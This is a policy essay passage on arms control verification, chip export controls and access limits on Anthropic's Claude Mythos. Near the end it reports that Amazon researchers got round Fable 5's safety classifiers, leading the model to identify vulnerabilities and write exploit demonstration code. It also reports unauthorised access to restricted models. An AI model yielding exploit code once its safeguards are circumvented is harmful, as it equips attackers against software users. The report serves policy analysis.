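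Alternatively, Soviet leaders may have believed Nixon and expanded the programme anyway. Zilinskas argues that planners saw an advantage in weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against, for use after a nuclear exchange or against China's much larger population. If so, the Soviet Union faced the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which American disarmament made racing alone more attractive and better proof of American sincerity would not have helped.

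The renunciation was a weak signal of peaceful intent. The United States had said that the weapons had little military use, and it kept its nuclear forces, so an aggressive American government could have given up biological weapons almost as easily as a peaceful one. A real and fairly public act of restraint was not enough to prevent the Soviet expansion, though the evidence does not show that the renunciation or the false reports caused it.

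### The failed protocol and the chemical weapons ban

In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the biological convention. By 2001 they had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat. Documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that they were also concerned about defensive research and confidential business information.

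In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects that made the worry about defensive research easier to understand. In one, the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to test how it worked. In another, the Pentagon assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials regarded these projects as defensive, but a foreign inspector would have had trouble telling them from weapons work.

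Chemical weapons present a similar problem, since the same industry makes pesticides and nerve agents, yet governments agreed to inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and international inspectors check them. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that these companies pressed for limits on the inspections, and that armies had less to fear because chemical weapons played only a small part in their plans.

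Inspectors also have more to look for in a chemical plant. An army needs tons of nerve agent and large amounts of specific ingredients to make it, whereas a laboratory can destroy its germs before a visit and regrow them from a tiny sample. But chemical inspections have not stopped all cheating. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of an American attack, and investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons.

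### When can a ban hold without inspections?

Coe and Vaynman offer a general answer in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. Under a deal, the watching state gives the other better terms on whatever they dispute. If it catches the other arming, it withdraws those terms, and the two go back to an arms race or a war. Without inspections, the deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

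The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance of detecting secret work that has not yet succeeded | varies |
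| S | What the two states together gain from having the deal | 1 |
| k | Cost of one period of secret work | 0.02 |
| W − V | How much better off the cheat is with the weapon than if caught and punished | 2 |

The watching state learns of the cheating with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). In the model, everyone finds out if the weapon works. If it does not work yet, the watching state learns of the cheating only if intelligence detects the effort.

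With these values, the expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 − 0.02, or 0.34. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), where τ is the chance of detection. If τ is 0.1, the loss is only about 0.25, so the state cheats and no deal is possible. If τ is 0.3, the loss rises to about 0.40 and the deal can hold. The loss exceeds the gain once τ is above about 0.22.

The usefulness of the weapon matters as much as detection. If W − V is 1 instead of 2, the gain from cheating falls to 0.16. The loss is 0.18 even when τ is zero, so the deal can hold without monitoring. This may help explain the biological convention. American officials thought biological weapons had little military use, which would make a treaty without inspections a reasonable risk. Soviet planners evidently valued the weapons more.

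The Soviet case also contradicts one of the model's assumptions. Coe and Vaynman expect a newly armed state to reveal its weapon, because it can then bargain harder. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but it denied having any. If a state prefers to hide a weapon even after it works, the formula overstates the chance that anyone will learn of the cheating.

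### How inspections can undo a deal

Inspectors might reach the threshold if spies and satellites cannot. But even if inspectors made detection certain, the inspected state could still expel them and arm openly. With the values above, it needs about 0.38 of the gain from the deal (0.2 × 2 − 0.02/0.9) to make staying in the deal worthwhile, which leaves at most 0.62 for the inspecting state.

Now suppose the inspectors also learn where the other state's defences are weak. If this makes an attack worth 0.5 more to the inspecting state than having no deal, that state still does better by keeping the deal, but at 0.7 more it would rather attack. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses inspections even if it has nothing to hide. More limited inspections might be safe, but they might also miss too much, which is the transparency-security trade-off again.

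Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, most often at presidential palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. That office had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials worry that the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

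Iraq's case is better evidence for why it resisted inspections in the 1990s than for what caused the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is doubtful, because UN inspectors returned in November 2002, entered palaces and found no stocks of banned weapons, and the United States invaded before they had finished. An American government determined to remove Saddam might not have accepted any proof.

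The period between the world wars provides a cleaner comparison, because the same governments tried to limit several kinds of weapon. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without inspections. But a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked which it was making. Britain refused such inspections because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was; the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and French leaders might have stopped believing the promise if they had seen how few weapons it had. Governments never agreed limits on aircraft or armies.

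Cold War arms control agreements mostly covered weapons that each side could watch from outside. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. By SALT I in 1972, the United States had stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites.

### Why are some technologies easier to control?

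Vaynman and Volpe give a different explanation for the change between 1964 and 1972. (Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies.) In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its space rockets and long-range missiles from the same sites with the same boosters, so satellites could find the sites but not determine their purpose. Later it moved its missiles into underground silos at remote bases, while space rockets grew larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could then tell the two apart. If this account is right, how easily a technology can be verified depends on its history of use as well as its physics, and governments can sometimes make a weapon easier to verify by deploying it differently.

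Military and civilian rockets had become easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian uses are by its physical features, how much military and civilian development overlap, how states deploy it, and how fast someone could convert it from one use to the other. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

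The other measure is integration, meaning how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Inspecting them is risky because inspectors checking one weapon will see much else. A nuclear fuel plant is separate from the rest of a country's forces, so a visit reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. A drone factory, by contrast, may supply many kinds of military unit and hold valuable commercial designs.

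Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 weapons technologies from the sixteenth century to 2020. Some technologies changed type over time, which gives 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Main obstacle to a treaty | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Few obstacles | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970: the superpowers agreed limits |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Detecting cheating | 6 | Nuclear fuel production: states accept close inspection |
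| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Protecting secrets | 16 | Warships: treaties relied on intelligence instead of inspectors |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Both | 5 | Satellites and spacecraft after 1970: talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

They call the last group the "dead zone". It consists of cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, and space technology since 1970. The talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and in 1978 Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could expose sensitive information. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s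 also failed.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the one treaty in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it had no working verification. This is fair, given that the Soviet Union violated it, but a theory that predicts no treaty is hard to refute if a bad treaty also counts as support. Their classification of chemical and biological technology is also open to question. They describe both kinds of weapon as handled by a few specialised military units, and both civilian industries as part of the wider economy. Yet they class chemical technology as having few uses, because of its small military role, and modern biotechnology as having many. Much of their explanation for why only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors depends on this classification.

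### Where does AI fit?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code. An inspector would need access to its inner workings to check it. But armies and companies are likely to use similar AI in many other systems, so this access could expose weaknesses in those systems too. They conclude that efforts to limit military AI will face "insurmountable" problems, even if the rivals come to agree that limits would benefit both.

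This is a forecast. AI is not one of their 24 technologies, and their rules exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. The categories can also change, as the rockets show.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who works at the AI company OpenAI, applies the two measures to foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. He agrees that outsiders will often struggle to tell which of these models' many uses are military. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help to sort casualties on a battlefield, and developers could adapt a customer-service model for intelligence analysis. But he argues that the difficulty varies with the stage of development, and he separates a model's inputs from its abilities, the systems that developers build on it, and how people finally use it. Among the inputs, he considers computing power more promising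 for verification than data or algorithms. He adds that AI could itself help analysts distinguish military from civilian activity, though it could also flood them with false information.

Hickey's proposals include limits on particular weapons that use AI, modelled on the 1987 missile treaty. These limits would not require inspections of AI in general. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach to chemical and biological weapons. It banned their use in war, which other countries could observe, but left states free to make and store them. Such rules expose few secrets, but other countries can respond to a violation only after the harm has happened.

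## Advanced chips: export controls and suspicion of hidden functions

Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted chip exports to limit China's progress in AI. Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs in the United States and TSMC makes in Taiwan. Exporters need a US licence to send the most powerful ones to China. The first rule also covered machines that Chinese companies would need to make their own chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out.

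BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, warned in 2022 that China could use advanced computing to design nuclear and other weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Because that aim was broader, Chinese officials could see the military reasons as cover for holding back their whole economy.

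The controls depend on what a chip can do, because nobody can tell from a chip whether its buyer will use it for online shopping or weapons design. BIS relies mainly on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200 score about 15,800. The first rule also limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. BIS extended the controls to chips like the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then produced the H20, which scores about 2,400.

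### Reversals and retaliation

| Date | American step | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Complains to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Extends the controls to the H800 | Restricts exports of graphite |
| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory chips and more machines | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
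| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales, which it had stopped in April | Questions Nvidia about hidden functions and discourages purchases |
| September 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Announces broad controls on rare earths |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | Holds up purchases, then allows some |
| November 2026 | Requires licences when overseas data centres rent chips to Chinese companies on a large scale | Threatens countermeasures |

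China's strongest countermeasure is restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the American blacklist rule, it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. At the end of the month, President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce. China suspended its new controls, and the United States suspended the blacklist rule through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

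The dates suggest retaliation, and China's commerce ministry blamed the American steps of the previous weeks. But officials could hardly have devised such a detailed system in ten days, so the American rule probably explains the timing of China's action better than it explains why the system was ready.

Beijing saw hostile intent in the American ban on selling H20 chips to China, and also in the decision to lift it. When the Trump administration allowed sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the chip, and the *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remarks had offended senior leaders.

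The H200 offer came with more conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company's shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Trump also wanted 25% of the proceeds for the government. Taking a share of the revenue gives others reason to doubt that the government considers the exports dangerous.

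On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Before then, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could pay someone else's data centre there to do its computing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

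The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Computing for the recommendation systems of shops and social media, which BIS considers less dangerous, is also exempt. To apply that second exemption, someone must establish what a customer is doing with the chips, a difficulty that a limit based on performance had avoided.

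John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China had exploited such gaps for years and called China "our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump left for Asia that same day, expecting to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen.

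Trump's remarks made American intentions harder to judge. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a suspected chip smuggler, to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Both Beijing and Congress could conclude that enforcement was negotiable.

### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, writes that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, and later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.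 Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other suppliers kept selling it Nvidia's chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. The *New York Times* had reported that American intelligence believed China's security ministry had recruited her. Nobody has independently verified this, and Beijing denies it, according to Cole's *Chinese state media celebrates Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026). Jensen Huang also disputes that she is a Chinese agent (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained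 that the company had obeyed export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

The affair quickly affected trade. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Nvidia stopped shipping the chips it was licensed to sell in China. It is less clear that the affair caused the rule on rented chips, because the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the subject and the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The affair may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

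Many in the US Congress saw evidence that Nvidia could not be trusted to keep its chips out of China. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026) called the security concerns an excuse for containing their country.

### Do the controls preserve a lead that buys safety?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for the controls in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writing that denying chips to China would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. For this to work, the controls have to reduce China's computing power, the shortage has to slow the development of its models, and those in the lead have to use the time gained to work on safety.

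China has much less computing power than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the capacity in its survey of large AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Legal chip sales to China have become small. Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 2% of its $115.8 billion total revenue.

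Smuggling offsets part of this, though nobody knows how much. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could do as much arithmetic as 940,000 H20s. Analysts think Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s that year. The H20 is better at running models than this comparison suggests because it has fast memory. McGuire considers how many chips were diverted the most important question for the December 2026 hearings, and Huang did not answer it.

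If both sides know the same methods, a shortage of chips delays the side with less computing power by log *k* / log *g* years. Here *k* is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the other side's, and *g* is the factor by which both sides' effective computing power grows each year, through more chips and more efficient methods together.

| Leader's advantage (*k*) | Yearly growth (*g*) | Delay |
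|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 100 times | 6 months |

The growth rates are invented, but the first row uses roughly the ratio that Epoch found between the two countries. Epoch also estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. The last row shows that a given advantage in chips provides a shorter lead as progress speeds up.

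None of this proves that the controls created the gap, since American companies led before October 2022 and have more money to spend. The best evidence that the controls matter is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Yet DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s, the chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first rule, so the early controls still let Chinese developers buy capable chips.

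The last step, that a lead increases safety, has the least support. A seven-month lead over China does not protect an American company from an American rival two months behind. The danger that Stafford and colleagues see in closely matched competitors applies to these companies too. Export controls can give the United States time, but something else has to stop its companies from using that time to race each other.

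### Do they push China towards independence?

Huang has often argued the opposite, that the controls deprive American companies of a market and push China to build its own chips. He has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but much of the evidence about China's intentions supports him. In 2024 China created its largest state investment fund for chips yet, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025 it told data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero by October 2025.

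But China wanted independence well before 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan set targets for making more of its own chips. American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020 then made the danger of relying on foreign suppliers obvious. The later controls seem instead to have changed the behaviour of Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's better chips whatever their government wanted. Once these companies could no longer count on getting Nvidia's chips, Huawei gained customers who would pay for its own chips and help to improve them.

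China's output of AI chips has not kept up with its ambitions. A senior BIS official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He supports the controls, and the later figures are forecasts. China could be trying harder and still falling further behind because the United States also restricts the machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers need. There is therefore better evidence that controls make China more determined than that they speed up its progress.

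China's reluctance to buy the H20 and H200 is harder to interpret. China may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales or to hold out for better chips. It also had reason to doubt that supplies would last, a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. The United States had allowed, blocked and again allowed sales of the H20 within two years, and Nvidia's halt to licensed shipments in November 2026 showed that even a buyer with every permission could lose its supply. Congress may make the policy steadier. McGuire expects Congress to pass a law by the end of 2026 that would restrict sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Such a law would make American refusals more predictable, but it would not make American offers to sell more believable.

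### Location checks and remote shutdown

If the United States could verify where a chip was, it could catch smuggling without stopping sales to whole countries. The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server there. However, a slow reply may only mean that the network is slow, and a smuggler who extracted the key could reply from anywhere.

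The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to build location checks into export-controlled chips. The original bill set a 180-day deadline for these checks and required officials to study further security features. Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026, when lawmakers who objected to Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO urged its passage, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026).

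A location check needs to reveal only a rough distance, but the buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip does nothing else, because an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that its maker can update. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of spying or control) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

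Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. But two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, not in Nvidia's chips. Even so, a Chinese buyer now had evidence that the American government would tamper with a delivery. The licence terms for the H200 added another worry by requiring a laboratory in the United States to test samples of the chips before export.

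Even a small suspicion can prevent a purchase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips bring China a benefit of 10 in normal times, but that losing them all in a crisis would do it 200 in harm. China should then refuse them if it puts the chance of a remote shutdown above 5%. The more it relies on the chips, the greater the harm and the lower the chance it can accept. If it keeps enough Chinese chips to cut the harm to 50, it can accept a chance of up to 20%. Having Chinese chips to fall back on could therefore make China more willing to buy American ones.

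Nvidia could offer better proof by opening its designs and software to Chinese inspectors, but this would expose trade secrets and perhaps flaws in chips that American companies and agencies also use. This is the transparency-security trade-off, with the seller bearing the risk. A less intrusive option is to let buyers run a check themselves, using published code. Nvidia announced optional software of roughly this kind in December 2025. It may reassure honest buyers, but smugglers can decline to install it. A compulsory check would catch more smugglers but give honest buyers more to fear. Chip features designed to verify a future AI treaty would face the same problem.

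### The elliptic-curve seeds

Suspicion of hidden functions can last for decades even when it is wrong. In 2000 the United States adopted a standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method that now protects much of the world's internet traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, had supplied the "seed" numbers behind the standard's curves without explaining where they came from. A scrambling function turned each seed into a curve, so the agency could not choose a curve directly, but it could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve it wanted. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, three million tries would have given it a 95% chance of finding one.

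In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found how the seeds were generated in under half an hour of work. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for finding this out, reproduced the result. A backdoor is now much less plausible, because outsiders can rerun the process that produced the seeds. The NSA could have settled most of the doubt in 2000 by publishing that process. Instead, people searching for the origin followed an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

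Those who suspected the NSA had reason to. The agency also promoted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that its designer could have built in a backdoor. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, and the US standards agency withdrew the generator the next year. An outsider who trusted the NSA on both standards would probably have been wrong about this one.

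The seeds were a few short numbers, so they were far easier to clear of suspicion than a chip. Nvidia could publish the software that controls its chips in a form that lets buyers rebuild it and compare the result with what they received. But buyers could still check the circuits only by taking sample chips apart and comparing them with designs that Nvidia keeps secret.

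## Claude Mythos: limiting who may use a powerful AI model

In 2026 Anthropic, and then the US government, limited who could use powerful AI models that already existed, whereas chip controls limit who can build them. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and offered it only to selected defenders. Anthropic released a successor on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred all foreigners from using the successor, including citizens of allied countries.

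### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that used vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment.

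They also tested the model on programs with no known flaws, so it could not have memorised the answers. They put each program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy checked their reports.

In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. When another computer reported which pieces of a message had arrived, OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far away that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated the number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD then tried to write to a memory address that did not exist, and crashed. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less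 than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

In April, outsiders could check very few of these findings because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of some of its reports. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security, although a hash cannot show in advance how serious a flaw is. Specialists hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

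The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025 (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete the institute's second simulation (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

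### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The aim was to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a similar model. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's testers worried most about Mythos's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

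Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the end. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now depend on them. The researchers worry about the period before defenders adapt, when a careless release could give attackers the advantage.

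By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws now took longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Limiting access cost Anthropic sales, which is consistent with a costly signal of concern for safety. But the limits also brought the company publicity and influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. A company that cared only about its market position might have made the same choice, so outsiders could learn little about Anthropic's motives from the decision.

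### The June export order

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected defenders |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI says it is delaying GPT-5.6 |
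| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code without using it directly |
| 6 October | Anthropic sets up three levels of access for vetted security professionals |
| November | Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 to the public |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable and pass any that look like hacking to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8.

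Researchers at Amazon found a way round these safeguards. They got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

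Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic objected that if a narrow gap in the safeguards were reason enough for a recall, its rivals would have to stop releasing models too. It later tested eight other models, including a small one of its own and China's Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

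The government may have had a second reason. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models. Neither reason explains why the order was based on nationality, since an American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could. The most likely explanation is that the government could use its powers under export law immediately.

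Two weeks later the government allowed more than 100 "trusted" US companies and institutions, many of them among the country's largest, to use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same day OpenAI said it was delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of partners, whose details OpenAI gave to the authorities, could use it.

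To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, along with computing power to test them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw the episode as showing the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reports.

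Anthropic has kept two versions of its strongest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one version for vetted security and biology researchers and another, Fable 5.2, that has safeguards and is for everyone else. OpenAI also vets the people who use its most capable hacking models.

### Could allies still rely on American AI?

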